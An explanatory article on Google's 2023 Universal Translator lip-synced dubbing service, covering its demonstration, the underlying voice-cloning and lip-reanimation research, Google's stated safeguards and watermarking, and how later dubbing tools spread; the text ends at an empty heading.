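# Google's Universal Translator (2023): lip-synced AI video dubbing and the limits Google placed on it

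## What did Google show at I/O 2023?

Universal Translator is an experimental Google service that translates the speech in a video, imitates the speaker's voice in the new language and alters the speaker's lip movements to match the new words. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, presented it on 10 May 2023 at I/O, the company's annual developer conference. He used it as an example of a tool that could help students learn but could also be misused to make convincing fakes. Google gave access only to organizations it had authorized.

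Google published only a short demonstration of the service, a few sentences in blog posts and a paragraph in an annual report. It said almost nothing there about how the system works, so any technical account has to rely on earlier Google research that does not mention the service by name.

### Dubbing, cloned voices and altered lips

Dubbing means replacing the speech in a video with speech in another language. McCartney, Kwatra and colleagues (2022) made the case for it in *Improving Video Voice Dubbing Through Deep Learning*, a Google blog post published five months before the conference. A high share of YouTube videos are in English, but less than a fifth of the world's population speaks English as a first or second language. Dubbing also reaches people who cannot use subtitles because they cannot see the screen or do not read well.

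In conventional dubbing, the speaker's mouth keeps forming the original words. Viewers find this so distracting that they often look away from the mouth on purpose, as McCartney and colleagues noted. Producers with enough money rewrite the translated lines to roughly fit the lips, but this takes a lot of time and can make both the translation and the acting slightly worse. Someone also has to find a believable substitute voice for each person on screen.

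Voice cloning software synthesizes new speech that sounds like a particular person, and it can do so in a language that the person does not speak. Google calls this voice transfer or voice preservation. Lip sync software alters the picture until the lips fit the new audio, rather than adjusting the translation to fit the lips as an expensive producer would. Google calls this lip matching or lip reanimation.

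A deepfake is synthetic or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Taken literally, that definition covers a lecture dubbed this way, because the lecturer never spoke those Spanish sentences or moved their mouth like that. The technology news site TechSpot wrote in its report on the launch that editing a person in a video to put words in their mouth "is, essentially, a deepfake".

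The lecture differs from a forgery mostly in things outside the voice and lip software, such as whether the new words faithfully translate the old ones, whether the speaker agreed, and whether viewers know what they are watching. The models that generate the voice and lips work the same way whether the script is translated or invented. A service can make it difficult to substitute an invented script, for instance by producing the script itself from the original video and having people check the result. McCartney and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they placed their dubbing work in the wider category of synthetic media and warned that others could misuse it to mislead. Their defense was that they aimed for fidelity to the source video and worked only with the consent of its owners and speakers.

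### Manyika's presentation

Manyika spoke in the responsible AI section of the keynote, where he said Google had to be both "bold and responsible". In the accompanying post, *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (2023), he acknowledged a tension between the two aims and argued that Google should use it productively. He wrote that a company can be truly bold in the long term only if it is responsible from the start. The post describes many achievements, from flood forecasts to protein structures. His example of a Google product in which the two aims might conflict was Universal Translator.

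He gave a fuller version two days later in an interview with the business news program Marketplace, published as *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI* (2023). He said being bold meant looking for the uses of AI that would most benefit people, businesses and society. The risks that a responsible company had to watch for were inaccurate, toxic or biased outputs, misuse, and possible wider social effects that nobody yet understands. He gave Universal Translator as an example of a tool that could be misused, because the same technology that helps learners follow speech in another language can make deepfakes.

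That classification is a little too neat, because a dubbing system can do harm without a bad actor. If the translation is wrong, viewers hear the mistake in the lecturer's own voice and see the lecturer's mouth form it. They also lose the reminder that they are listening to a translation, which the mismatch in an ordinary dub provides.

On stage, Manyika described "an experimental AI video dubbing service" that "helps experts translate a speaker's voice" while matching the lip movements. His explanation, quoted in *Google AI Dubbing* by Slator, a trade publication for the language industry, covered only three steps. Translation models turn the speech into the new language, other models "replicate the style and the tone", and the system then matches the speaker's lips to the result.

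In a short demonstration, Manyika played a clip from an online college course that Arizona State University had helped to create. In the clip, a lecturer says many students do not realize that knowing when to ask for help, and then using it, is a mark of a productive adult. The audience heard the passage in English and then in Spanish, with the lecturer's lips moving to match the Spanish words. TechSpot considered the lip movements the highlight, though "not perfect just yet". Slator considered lip matching the most novel part because Amazon and specialist firms were already working on automatic dubbing.

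A single clip that Google chose is decent evidence that the method could work on a recorded lecture, but it doesn't show how often the method failed. Harder tests would have included two people talking at once, a speaker who turns away from the camera, or a joke with no Spanish equivalent.

### Was it real-time?

Google called Universal Translator a video dubbing service, demonstrated it on a recorded lecture and said that it helps experts do the work. Two weeks later, Google added that human review was part of the product. TechSpot reported that the service offered "real-time translations", but Google's own descriptions do not use that phrase and suggest otherwise, since human review is hard to reconcile with translating somebody while they talk.

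In earlier research on lip reanimation, McCartney and colleagues first trained a model on existing videos of the speaker, then generated new mouth movements. Universal Translator probably used the same design, though Google did not confirm this. If so, it needed preparation for every new face. The name may have led people to think it worked instantly, as the universal translators of science fiction do in conversation. Popular Science's *Google previews an AI-powered future at I/O 2023* (2023) kept closer to the demonstration, describing only a person speaking English whose words come out in Spanish, with the lips adjusted to match.

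### The claim about course completion

Manyika stressed the benefit to education. TechSpot reported that Google had "already seen promising results with an increase in course completion rates". TechEBlog's *Google Universal Translator AI Lip Sync Change Language* quotes Manyika in slightly weaker words: "we're seeing promising results in course completion rates." TechEBlog is a small gadget site and gives no source for the quotation, but the two accounts are similar enough that he very probably said something like this.

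Google was more careful in writing, where it described what the service might do for learning. In his post the same day, Manyika wrote that it had "enormous potential for increasing learning comprehension" and did not mention completion rates. McHugh-Johnson (2023) wrote in *100 things we announced at I/O 2023*, the company's recap of the event, that it "could hugely help learning comprehension".

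None of these statements comes with a figure, a comparison group or a study, so "promising results" could mean anything from a large gain across many courses to a small one in a single pilot class. The lack of a comparison group is the bigger problem, because students who choose a Spanish version of a course may differ from those who take it in English. Even if the Spanish version did raise completion, the translation alone could be the cause, in which case subtitles or an ordinary voice-over might have worked as well.

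A researcher could test what the altered lips contribute by giving two groups of students the same Spanish audio and altering the speaker's lips in only one group's video. A similar test could compare the cloned voice with a stock voice. These comparisons bear on Manyika's dilemma because the cloned voice and altered lips make the tool useful to a forger, a risk that a lecture with translated subtitles doesn't carry. If most of the educational benefit comes from translation, these two riskier features add little.

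Google discussed the evidence again in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), a yearly account of how it applies the rules for AI that it set itself in 2018. The report calls the service "Universal Dubbing", but it is almost certainly the same one, since Google describes automated lip dubbing, a risk of believable deepfakes, and access for authorized partners only. Google made a stronger claim this time, writing that "rigorous research" with partners at the University of Arizona showed that the method clearly helped non-native English speakers "learn a language faster" when they watched a realistic, automatically dubbed video.

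The University of Arizona and Arizona State University are different institutions, so either Google had a second academic partner or somebody mixed up the names. The reported outcome has also changed, from finishing a course and understanding lectures to learning a language faster. It is unclear which language Google meant, since a Spanish dub lets a Spanish speaker follow along without English and would not obviously teach them any. The claim again comes with no figure or reference to a publication.

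The vagueness matters more because the claim was not only marketing. The research was also part of the case for building a tool that Google itself considered risky. According to Google, its internal reviewers approved the project because of its clear benefits for students, but outsiders could not check the research. It is quite plausible that students do better when they can follow a course in their own language, but Google's statements provide little evidence of this and none about the effect of lip-syncing.

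### Who was already using it

Although the service was called "experimental", it was not quite a laboratory prototype. On 25 May 2023, fifteen days after the keynote, Manyika and Dean (2023) called it a product in *Google Research at I/O 2023*. They reported that Google's dubbing technologies had already been used for educational content, advertising campaigns and "creator content", meaning videos by people who publish on platforms such as YouTube, and that more was to come. Their account was authoritative because Jeff Dean was chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research.

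Manyika and Dean wrote that the dubbing work draws on "dozens" of machine-learning technologies, and that "these technologies" had been used across the different kinds of video. They did not claim that Google had used all of them on every video, so an advertisement might have had a translated voice but unaltered lip movements. The passage does show that the work was in use outside the laboratory before most people heard of it.

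Some of the output was public even earlier, in December 2022, when McCartney and colleagues announced dubbed versions of two educational series, *AI for Anyone* and *Machine Learning Foundations with TensorFlow*, on Google's channel for developers in Latin America. Their sample clips combined a cloned voice with altered lip movements, and included dubs from English to Spanish and from Spanish to English. Universal Translator looks like a continuation of this work, though that is an inference from their matching functions.

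The use of the service in advertising fits poorly with the educational argument Manyika made for it on stage. Google wrote that its reviewers had approved the project for research and educational purposes, and described guardrails it was putting in place as the service expanded, but it dated neither the approval nor the expansion. By May 2023, the uses already included advertising. Advertisers gain from a spokesperson who appears to speak fluent Spanish, and that may be a good reason to offer the service.

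### What Google left out

Several basic facts are missing from the company's announcements:

- **Partners.** Google did not name the organizations it had authorized. Arizona State University supplied the example, but Google did not say whether the university could run the service itself or had simply let Google dub its lecture.
- **Experts.** Manyika said that the tool helps "experts", and Slator noticed that he did not explain who they were or what they would do. They may have been translators who correct the script. The human review that Manyika and Dean mentioned would fit that reading.
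- **Languages.** The keynote showed English to Spanish. Google published no list of other languages and no measure of quality for any of them.
- **Models.** "Next-generation translation models" is as specific as the description gets. Manyika and Dean discussed the language model PaLM 2, the speech recognition system Chirp and the audio generator AudioLM in the same post, and it is tempting to assume that Universal Translator used them. They did not connect any of the three to dubbing.
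- **Volume.** Google gave no count of videos, hours or viewers.

The last gap makes the policy hardest to judge. Google's public statements about restricted access are consistent with staff checking a dozen lectures line by line or with thousands of advertisements passing through mostly automatic filters. The risk of error and misuse would be very different in those two cases.

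## How can software translate a voice and move the speaker's lips?

Google has not published a design for Universal Translator. The closest evidence is a dubbing system that DeepMind and Google described in 2020, a 2021 Google paper on animating one person's face from audio, and the December 2022 post by McCartney and colleagues. Yu Zhang worked on the 2020 system and co-wrote the 2022 post, and Vivek Kwatra co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the post. Google may have replaced any part of these methods by May 2023, so this section describes their history and can only guess at how the product worked.

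### One sentence through the 2020 system

*Large-scale multilingual audio visual dubbing* (Yang, Shillingford and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built mainly to translate educational videos. To translate an English lecture into Spanish, the system first uses speech recognition to turn the speech into text, then a translation model to turn the text into Spanish. People then correct the errors from both steps by hand. Yang and colleagues found that this editing improved the result substantially, because small mistakes can be jarring. For example, the system might read the "y" in the equation y = mx + b aloud as the Spanish word for "and."

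A text-to-speech model then speaks the Spanish text in the lecturer's voice. The developers first trained this model on speech from many speakers in many languages, with each speaker using only one. The model takes a speaker label and a language label along with the text, so an operator can keep the speaker and switch the language. The lecturer is not among those speakers, so the developers fine-tuned the model by training it further on the lecturer's sentences and transcripts. A natural voice that resembled the speaker typically required at least 10 minutes of speech, which a full lecture supplies but a 30-second advertisement does not.

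The Spanish sentence will rarely last exactly as long as the English one. If the original takes 4 seconds and the translation takes 5, the system would have to play the new audio at 1.25 times its normal speed to make it fit, but Yang and colleagues changed the speed only slightly. They could also stretch the video to 5 seconds by running it at 80% speed, but that would slow the lecturer's hands and blinks too. When a translation ran much too long, they rewrote it by hand. If an editor trimmed the Spanish to 4.4 seconds, a 10% speed-up would make it fit. Yang and colleagues considered automatic translation to a matching length an open problem.

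The last step is to edit the picture. Software finds the face in each frame, cuts out a square around it, and rotates and scales the square so that the eyes are in the same place each time. The lip-sync model generates a new mouth to fit the Spanish audio. The software then reverses the rotation and scaling and pastes the inside of the face back into the frame, with a blurred edge to hide the seam. The hair, the hands and the background remain from the original footage.

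All of this assumed that only one person on screen speaks at a time. In interviews where people alternate quickly, the software could not tell reliably enough who was talking. Google showed a lecture at I/O, and lectures are close to the easiest case for this design.

### Training without the ideal videos

The ideal training data would be pairs of videos in which the same person, with the same head movements in the same light, says two different things. Nobody can film that at scale. Yang and colleagues used ordinary videos instead: they hid the mouth and trained the model to fill it back in from the sound. In slightly simplified notation, the model $g$ learns to satisfy

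$$X = g(X_M, A, R; \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the original sequence of face images, $X_M$ is the same sequence with a rectangular mask over the mouth, and $A$ is the original audio. $R$ is a set of reference images that show the same person's mouth at other moments, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. In words: given the rest of the face, the sound, and some examples of this person's lips and teeth, rebuild the missing mouth. To dub a video, the operator swaps in the translated audio $\tilde{A}$ and gets new images $\tilde{X}$:

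$$\tilde{X} = g(X_M, \tilde{A}, R; \theta)$$

The model learns only which mouth shapes go with which sounds, so its training involves no translation. The formula also doesn't restrict where the new audio comes from.

The method has a weakness that Yang and colleagues called "information leak". During training, the hidden mouth always matches the audio, so the model can predict the mouth's shape from other clues as well as it can from the audio. A model that relies on those clues does badly when dubbing, because it draws the English mouth movements while the Spanish audio plays.

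Some of these clues are subtle. If the software positioned each face using the forehead and chin, the whole face would shift within the square when the speaker's mouth opened and the chin dropped. The model could then infer how far the jaw had opened from the position of the face, without using the sound. Yang and colleagues therefore aligned faces using only points on the eyes and nose. They also made the mask large enough that the surrounding skin did not reveal the lip shape. For the reference images, they left out the frame the model was trying to rebuild and kept only the lip region of the others. They called such details "absolutely critical" and noted that researchers rarely discuss them.

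Later work suggests that masks never solved the problem completely. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *JOLT3D*, found that some newer systems with rectangular masks kept the original chin line, which made faces look too long or too short. A larger mask could cause flickering around the mouth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Inpainting to Editing*, used a masked model only to make altered copies of real videos. They then trained another model to turn each copy back into the real video, given the real audio. The copies and real videos served as a substitute for the pairs that nobody can film, and the final model works from the whole face with no mask.

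### How good was it?

Yang and colleagues drew their training videos from about 90,000 hours of captioned speech on YouTube. They discarded clips with blurry or small faces and clips in which the face did not match the sound, such as voice-overs, and kept roughly 5%. They mostly give the dataset's size as 3,700 hours in 20 languages, but give 3,130 hours in 18 languages when comparing it with other datasets, perhaps because they counted two versions. About three quarters of the dataset was English.

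After this general training, they fine-tuned the lip-sync model on recordings of the person in the video, or on the video itself if they had no others. To test what each stage contributed, they asked people to rate the naturalness of silent clips from 1 to 5, and the match between lips and sound from 1 to 3.

| Training | Naturalness (out of 5) | Synchronization (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| General training only | 2.35 | 1.93 |
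| Target speaker only | 2.45 | 1.67 |
| General training, then fine-tuning | 3.04 | 2.12 |

The model trained only on the target speaker produced slightly better images but worse synchronization, probably because a few minutes of footage of one person contain few combinations of sound and mouth shape. Using both training stages improved both measures, but the best version was still only "fair" on the naturalness scale and just above "partially matched" on the synchronization scale. These scores suggest that the system would not fool many people, though it is hard to know how strict the raters were without ratings of real footage for comparison.

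### One face in three dimensions

Lahiri, Kwatra and colleagues (2021), in *LipSync3D*, trained a separate model for each speaker, using a single video that was usually 2 to 5 minutes long. An earlier system that animated Barack Obama had used at least 14 hours of video.

Lahiri and colleagues could use so little footage because they simplified what the model had to learn. In an ordinary video, the pixels around a mouth change when the person speaks, but also when the head turns or the light shifts. The researchers removed those other changes before training. They used software to track 468 points on the face, built a 3D surface from those points, and unrolled the skin onto a flat image that always faces forward. To even out the lighting, they compared the left and right halves of the face and brightened whichever was darker at each point. They then matched every frame to one reference frame,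 assuming that the skin itself does not change color.

The model uses about a quarter of a second of audio around each frame to predict the shape of the face and the appearance of the mouth. It also takes the previous image it generated as an input, because the mouth otherwise jittered during silences. The software then reverses the head position and lighting steps to fit the new mouth into the target video. Training took 3 to 5 hours per speaker. After that, the research code could process new footage of that speaker slightly slower than real time at its highest quality.

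Lahiri and colleagues showed 35 raters, 14 of them researchers, 29 clips each, a mix of real and synthetic videos. The raters judged the LipSync3D clips to be real 71.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% for real videos. They gave the lip sync 2.46 out of 3 (real videos got 2.95) and the picture 4.10 out of 5 (real videos got 4.55). LipSync3D had the best average among the synthetic methods on all three questions, although its lead over one rival on lip sync and another on picture quality was not statistically significant.

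These scores cannot be compared with the 2020 ratings because the clips, the raters and the wording of the scales all differed. The 71.6% is still striking because the study asked these raters outright whether each clip was fake, which a student watching a lecture has little reason to ask. But the test used few clips, and the developers ran it themselves.

### The personalized pipeline of 2022

In December 2022, McCartney and colleagues described a system that draws on both lines of work. For the voice, they again fine-tuned parts of a multilingual text-to-speech model on recordings of the speaker. They mixed these recordings with the original multilingual data in a fixed ratio, presumably so that the model would not lose its other languages while it learned the new voice.

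A personalized model, trained in stages on existing videos of the speaker, moves the lips. It first predicts the 3D shape and skin texture of the face from the dubbed audio, setting aside head position and lighting as LipSync3D does. A generative adversarial network then blends this face into the original video. In such a network, one model produces images and others, called discriminators, are trained to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminators check picture quality, smoothness over time, and the match between lips and sound. A final network sharpens the result to make it photorealistic.

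McCartney and colleagues called the dubbed videos "demonstrably less distracting", but their demonstration consisted of sample clips, with no viewer ratings.

### Does it matter if the lips match?

Professional dubbers seem to care less about matching lip movements than one might expect. *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) examines 319.57 hours of video from 54 professionally produced Amazon shows recorded in English. Much of the analysis used a 35.68-hour subset with both Spanish and German dubs. The researchers grouped speech sounds that look alike on the lips and measured how often the original and dubbing actors made the same mouth shape at the same time. When the speaker's mouth was visible, the shapes matched for only about 12.4% of speech time, which was more than chance would produce but only slightly more than when the mouth was out of view.

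The dubbers did keep a steady speaking rate, which varied less than that of the original actors, so they were not rushing to squeeze lines in. By automatic measures, translation quality was not meaningfully worse when the mouth was on screen. The dubbers matched timing less closely. In an average line, the two actors' speech overlapped for about 66% of the time when either was talking. When they had to choose, dubbers seemed more willing to break the timing than to change their speaking rate. On that evidence, a professional would avoid speeding up a 5-second sentence to 1.25 times its original speed.

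Viewers may still value lip sync even though dubbers often sacrifice it. Dubbers cannot change the picture, so they can only improve the lip fit by giving up something else. Their choices suggest that lip fit matters less than a good translation and a natural voice, but not that viewers would be indifferent to it if they could have it without that sacrifice. Brannon and colleagues expected research on fitting speech to lips to be marginally useful at best, but thought that editing the mouth in the video might be different.

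*Improving Lip-Synchrony in Direct Audio-Visual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Goncalves, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon experiment that adjusted translated speech to fit the speaker's face. The researchers did not alter the face itself, partly because of concerns about deepfakes and consent. For English to Spanish, changing only the duration of the sounds reduced an automatic measure of lip mismatch from 11.6 to 10.68, with no loss of translation quality. The original videos scored 6.88, so most of the mismatch remained. Also training the system on reworded translations reduced the mismatch further, to 10.18, but lowered a standard translation score from 35.18 to 32.18. One rewording had turned "And that's powerful" into the Spanish for "It is very strong".

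Editing the picture removes this conflict, because the translator can choose the best words, but the timing problem remains. The 5-second sentence still has to fit a 4-second shot, and the speaker's gestures still follow the English.

### Lip sync in 2026

Newer systems need much less from each speaker. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *VidDub*, use one general model that takes the video, the new audio and a reference image, without hours of training for each new face. They also changed the training method, giving 30% of the clips in one stage somebody else's speech. The original mouth in those clips was forming the wrong words, so they stopped comparing the generated mouth with it and used a separate network to score how well the lips fit the new sound. Outside the mouth, the model still had to reproduce the original footage.

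Training still requires data, but the data no longer has to come from the person on screen. To build VidDub, Liu and colleagues started with a large pretrained video model and added 85,435 short clips of artificial people made by a video generator, along with filtered public footage. They then ran a lip-reading program on 30 dubbed English clips. The program got about 50% of the words wrong, compared with 17% for real footage and more than 90% for each of the seven outside methods tested. In a blind comparison with LatentSync, an openly available system from 2024, 15 bilingual raters preferred VidDub's synchronization in 123 of 150 judgments. They preferred LatentSync for preserving the person's identity in 100 of 150, and their overall preferences were nearly evenly split.

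Chen, Korem and colleagues (2026), in *JUST-DUB-IT*, replaced the chain of separate voice and lip programs with a single model that generates the speech and the picture together, which helps it fit the speech to the timing of the shot. On a set of 50 difficult videos, its speech missed the original duration by about 0.05 seconds on average, compared with about 2 seconds for two voice-cloning programs. However, its speech was less accurate, with a word error rate of 27%, compared with 16% and 6% for the other two. The model does not translate, so the user must supply the new dialogue as text. It can also change what people say in their own language.

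## What were the guardrails, and how were they judged?

In May 2023 Google named three safeguards for Universal Translator: access only for authorized partners, human review of the output, and safety checks. The company called such measures guardrails. Its statements in 2020 and 2022 were more specific, but they concern the dubbing research that probably led to the service.

| Date | Stated safeguards | Source | Stated of Universal Translator? |
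|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Lip-sync component not released; consent from video owners; visible watermarks | Yang and colleagues | No |
| 19 December 2022 | Consent from owners and speakers; output identifiable as generated; work under way on watermarks and provenance | McCartney and colleagues | No |
| 10 May 2023 | Unspecified guardrails; authorized partners only | Manyika | Yes |
| 25 May 2023 | Human review; safety checks; authorized partners only | Manyika and Dean | Yes |

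The older commitments are easier to verify. Anyone can see whether a video has a visible watermark, and a speaker knows whether Google asked for permission, but "safety checks" could mean anything from a filter that rejects videos of politicians to a clause in a contract. Manyika and Dean mentioned neither consent nor labels when they described the product, though Google may well have kept both.

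The consent rule became stricter between 2020 and 2022. Yang and colleagues obtained consent from the owners of the videos they translated. Their demonstration used only a few programming tutorials, so asking was easy, and they thanked three people by name for permission. But a video's owner is not always the person in it. A university may own a recorded lecture, for example, and the lecturer may not want a Spanish-speaking copy of their voice. McCartney and colleagues required permission from both the owner and the person in the video. They did not explain how Google would confirm that permissions were real, which would get harder if partners collected them on Google's behalf.

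Yang and colleagues did not release the lip-sync software, but their paper describes much of the method, including the layers of the network, the learning rates, the number of training steps and the coordinates of the mask over the mouth. A forger could not download the tool, but a well-funded team could have built something similar. The researchers also argued that harmful use was unlikely because the whole system performs translation. However, an operator who can edit the translation can make the person in the video appear to say anything.

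In December 2022, McCartney and colleagues wrote that Google was still working out its privacy standards and safeguards "before broader deployment". Five months later, Manyika and Dean did not say what the company had decided.

### Did Google promise to watermark the dubs?

A watermark is a visible or hidden signal that marks media as AI-generated. Slator reported that Universal Translator would soon carry watermarks. Basic Tutorials, a German technology site, wrote that Google wanted to watermark everything the service produced so that viewers would always know it was AI-generated.

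Google's written promise was less specific. In his post of 10 May, Manyika described Universal Translator and its restrictions in one paragraph. In the next, he gave "another way" Google follows its AI principles, writing that it would soon build watermarking, metadata and other techniques into its "latest generative models". He did not list the models or connect the promise to dubbing. Two days later, when Marketplace asked him about image watermarking, he spoke about images and AI-generated material in general.

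The two news sites most likely merged neighboring parts of the same presentation. Basic Tutorials also described the lip sync backwards, as a soundtrack adapted to the lips, so its account deserves less weight. The dubs may still have been marked. Google had put visible watermarks on its 2020 dubs, and labeling Universal Translator's output would have been consistent with that, but Google didn't commit to a label in either of its May 2023 posts on the service.

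### SynthID

Google then released a hidden watermark called SynthID. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind announced it on 29 August 2023, for images only and for a limited group of cloud customers. At that point it did not cover the voice or the moving picture in a dubbed video.

Google DeepMind extended its watermarking to audio on 16 November 2023, starting with a music generator called Lyria. According to DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023), the software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies change over time, and uses it to add an inaudible watermark. DeepMind designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. A dub's watermark would need to survive speed changes because editors may speed up the speech slightly to fit the shot.

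Google extended SynthID, its watermarking software, to video in May 2024. SynthID marks each frame and the soundtrack separately, so a detector can find a watermark in ten seconds of audio and none in the images. That suits dubbing, where the voice is entirely synthetic but most of each frame is real footage. Rijo reports that a later Google product, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, marks its synthesized speech with SynthID. The 2023 announcement of SynthID for audio does not mention Universal Translator.

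For a long time outsiders had no easy way to check for the mark. On 20 May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website for checking files, but only early testers could use it, and journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. Google opened the site to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). People can also check files in the Gemini app. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the app looks for SynthID and reads Content Credentials, which are metadata that record where a file came from and how it was changed.

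Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the website detects marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and that Apple is due to follow. The list does not include ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, even though Google (2026) had announced in May that ElevenLabs was adopting SynthID. That is probably the most important gap for dubbing. Google acknowledged in May that the approach works at scale only if more companies watermark their output.

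Failure to detect a watermark therefore proves little, because the file may come from a company that does not use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Google also concedes that in very rare cases the detector flags a file that never had one. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in the website's documents. The nearest published figure comes from DeepMind's own tests of a related watermark for still images. After severe edits, the detector found 99.72% of the marked images, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. Those results may not apply to a compressed video with a dubbed voice.

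### What "nearly 99%" means

A classifier is a program trained on examples to sort clips into real and synthetic. It does not need the cooperation of the software's maker, whereas a watermark helps only if the maker adds it. Manyika wrote in May 2023 that Google had trained a classifier to detect audio from AudioLM, its own audio generator, with "nearly 99% accuracy".

Accuracy is the share of clips that the program sorts correctly, and it reveals little about how far to trust an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier misses 1% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. It scans 100,000 clips, of which 1 in 1,000 is synthetic. That makes 100 synthetic clips and 99,900 real ones. The classifier flags 99 of the synthetic clips, but it also flags 999 of the real ones. The share of flagged clips that are synthetic is

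$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

So only about 9% of the flagged clips are fake, and a platform that deleted them all would delete about ten real recordings for each fake. A program that labeled every clip real would be more accurate, at 99.9%, but would catch no fakes.

The same classifier is much more useful to a journalist who already has good reason to doubt a recording. If half of the clips that reach the journalist are synthetic, 99% of the alarms are correct. A platform that scans everything mainly needs to reduce false alarms. In the example, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alarms to about half. This is why DeepMind sets SynthID's false alarm rate well below 1%.

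Manyika's figure also covers only AudioLM. He gave none for other companies' audio, for compressed or re-recorded clips, or for the cloned voices in Universal Translator. A classifier trained on one generator's audio may fail on another's, and a forger can choose which generator to use. In a 2025 paper that Rijo summarizes, DeepMind researchers argued against relying on classifiers for images. They called the classifiers' guesses unreliable and noted that even a correct guess does not reveal which system made the image.

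### Three ways a dub could mislead

Suppose an impersonator uploads a video of a stranger to make the stranger say something new in Spanish. Restricting access to partners stops nearly all such attempts, as does keeping the lip-sync software unreleased. The restriction fails if the impersonator works for a partner or steals a partner's login. The outcome then depends on whether anyone confirms the stranger's consent. A reviewer who compares the scripts would notice the invented words, but would not catch a faithful dub made without the speaker's consent. Google's unspecified safety checks might catch either one. A watermark would not prevent the forgery, but it could help expose it later.

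A partner who alters the translated script is harder to stop, because the partner has legitimate access, the speaker has agreed to a dub, and a speaker who knows no Spanish cannot check the result. The change may be as small as dropping "most" from a doctor's statement that a drug is safe for most adults. Such a cut could also be innocent, since editors shorten lines to fit the timing.

Human review can catch the missing word, but only if the reviewer compares both scripts and is independent of the partner. Manyika and Dean did not say who the reviewers were, and they described the purpose of the review as quality. A watermark does not distinguish the honest dub from the altered one, because both are AI-generated. However, SynthID's image version can carry a hidden message that distinguishes between customers, and a similar message in a dub might let Google trace it to the partner that made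 it.

A dub can also mislead when everyone who made it behaved well. For example, a university might publish a faithful, labeled Spanish dub of a lecture, and someone might copy it to another site without the label. Access limits, consent requirements and human review have no effect at that stage. A visible watermark stays in the picture unless someone crops or covers it. Provenance metadata is easier to lose, because many people will record their screen and some platforms strip metadata from uploads.

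A hidden watermark has the best chance of surviving, but a viewer has to suspect the clip and check it. Most viewers could not check a video for SynthID until Google added that function to the Gemini app in December 2025. A positive result shows only that AI generated or edited part of the clip, so the viewer might conclude that the lecture is a forgery even though the lecturer said all of it in English. A better label would state that the video is a translation made with the speaker's permission and point to the original. Provenance metadata could hold this information if it stayed attached to the video.

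### What commentators made of it

Launch coverage included only a sentence or two about the guardrails. TechSpot called the output essentially a deepfake and gave that as the reason for limiting access, but objected to neither the output nor the limit. The Decoder's *Google I/O 2023* (2023) also attributed the restriction to the risk of deepfakes, without comment. Basic Tutorials was harsher, calling the project "quite problematic" because someone could use it to attribute invented statements to real people. It still accepted that watermarks would make the editing obvious, relying on a promise that Google had probably not made.

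In *How Google Is Addressing AI Ethics*, an article on a programming tutorial site, Sandra Grauschopf used the service as her example of a product that could do both great good and great harm. She presented restricted access as Google's way of limiting the danger and raised no objection. Earlier in the article, she was disappointed that Google gave no details of its plans to compensate publishers, a complaint she could also have made about the guardrails. The clearest approval came from a Twitter user, quoted by Slator, who understood why Google would keep the product private but expected the technology to spread anyway.

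Slator noted that Manyika never identified the "experts", which was the most useful criticism of the design, although Slator did not pursue it. Their employer matters because translators working for Google could catch a script that a partner had altered, while those working for the partner might be the people altering it. None of these reports asked who the partners were or how an organization became one.

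None of them quoted a voice actor or a researcher who studies forged media, either. Voice actors had an obvious interest because the service clones the original speaker's voice where a producer would otherwise hire an actor to dub it.

Researchers criticized Google's motto, "bold and responsible," in Gerrit De Vynck's profile of Manyika for *The Washington Post* later in 2023. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney and former visiting researcher at Google, said the motto "just sounds like a slogan." Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, said that Google's products were already causing harm and that big companies were releasing them with little or no oversight.

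Neither Kneese nor Johnson was talking about Universal Translator. Kneese's objection fits it poorly, because Google held this tool back but had opened her main example, the chatbot Bard, to the public. Johnson's objection fits better, because without details, "guardrails" and "safety checks" are about as vague as the slogan.

Manyika gave his fullest answer to such doubts in a Marketplace interview on 12 May. With a US election year approaching, Meghan McCarty Carino asked whether companies should build tools to counteract the harms their own technology introduces. Manyika said misinformation was the reason for Google's work on watermarks and its care about releases: "just because we can doesn't mean we should." He said Google asks itself whether it has done everything it can to make a product safe. He added that technology companies could not solve the problem alone and that governments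 would need to be involved.

The restriction on Universal Translator is a fair example of that principle, since Google had a working tool and chose not to release it widely. But Google asks itself those questions, and outsiders see only the decision. McCarty Carino raised this in the second part of the interview, Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023). She mentioned the departures from Google's AI ethics team and asked how the public could trust the products when people inside the company disagreed about them.

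Manyika called the disagreement healthy and said some colleagues thought Google was moving too fast and others too slowly. He pointed to the AI principles Google published in 2018 and its yearly progress reports, and conceded that the company does not always get things right. The reports are real disclosure, but Google writes them itself, and in the report for 2023 it defended the dubbing service with research that outsiders could not check. McCarty Carino also asked who should deal with wider harms, such as mass job losses or a breakdown of social trust. In the edited transcript, Manyika answered at length about jobs and did not return to trust.

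## Did limiting access keep lip-synced dubbing out of general use?

Google's limits did not keep lip-synced dubbing out of general use. In October 2023, five months after Manyika's demonstration, a startup with 25 employees released a free phone app that translated a person's speech, imitated their voice and altered their lip movements to match. Coursera, Meta and Amazon have since added lip-synced dubbing to services with very large audiences. Google's YouTube now offers dubbing to creators in general, but as of November 2026 it offered lip sync only to selected channels.

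Whether the restriction prevented any harm is a separate question, and a much harder one.

### "Available everywhere anyway"

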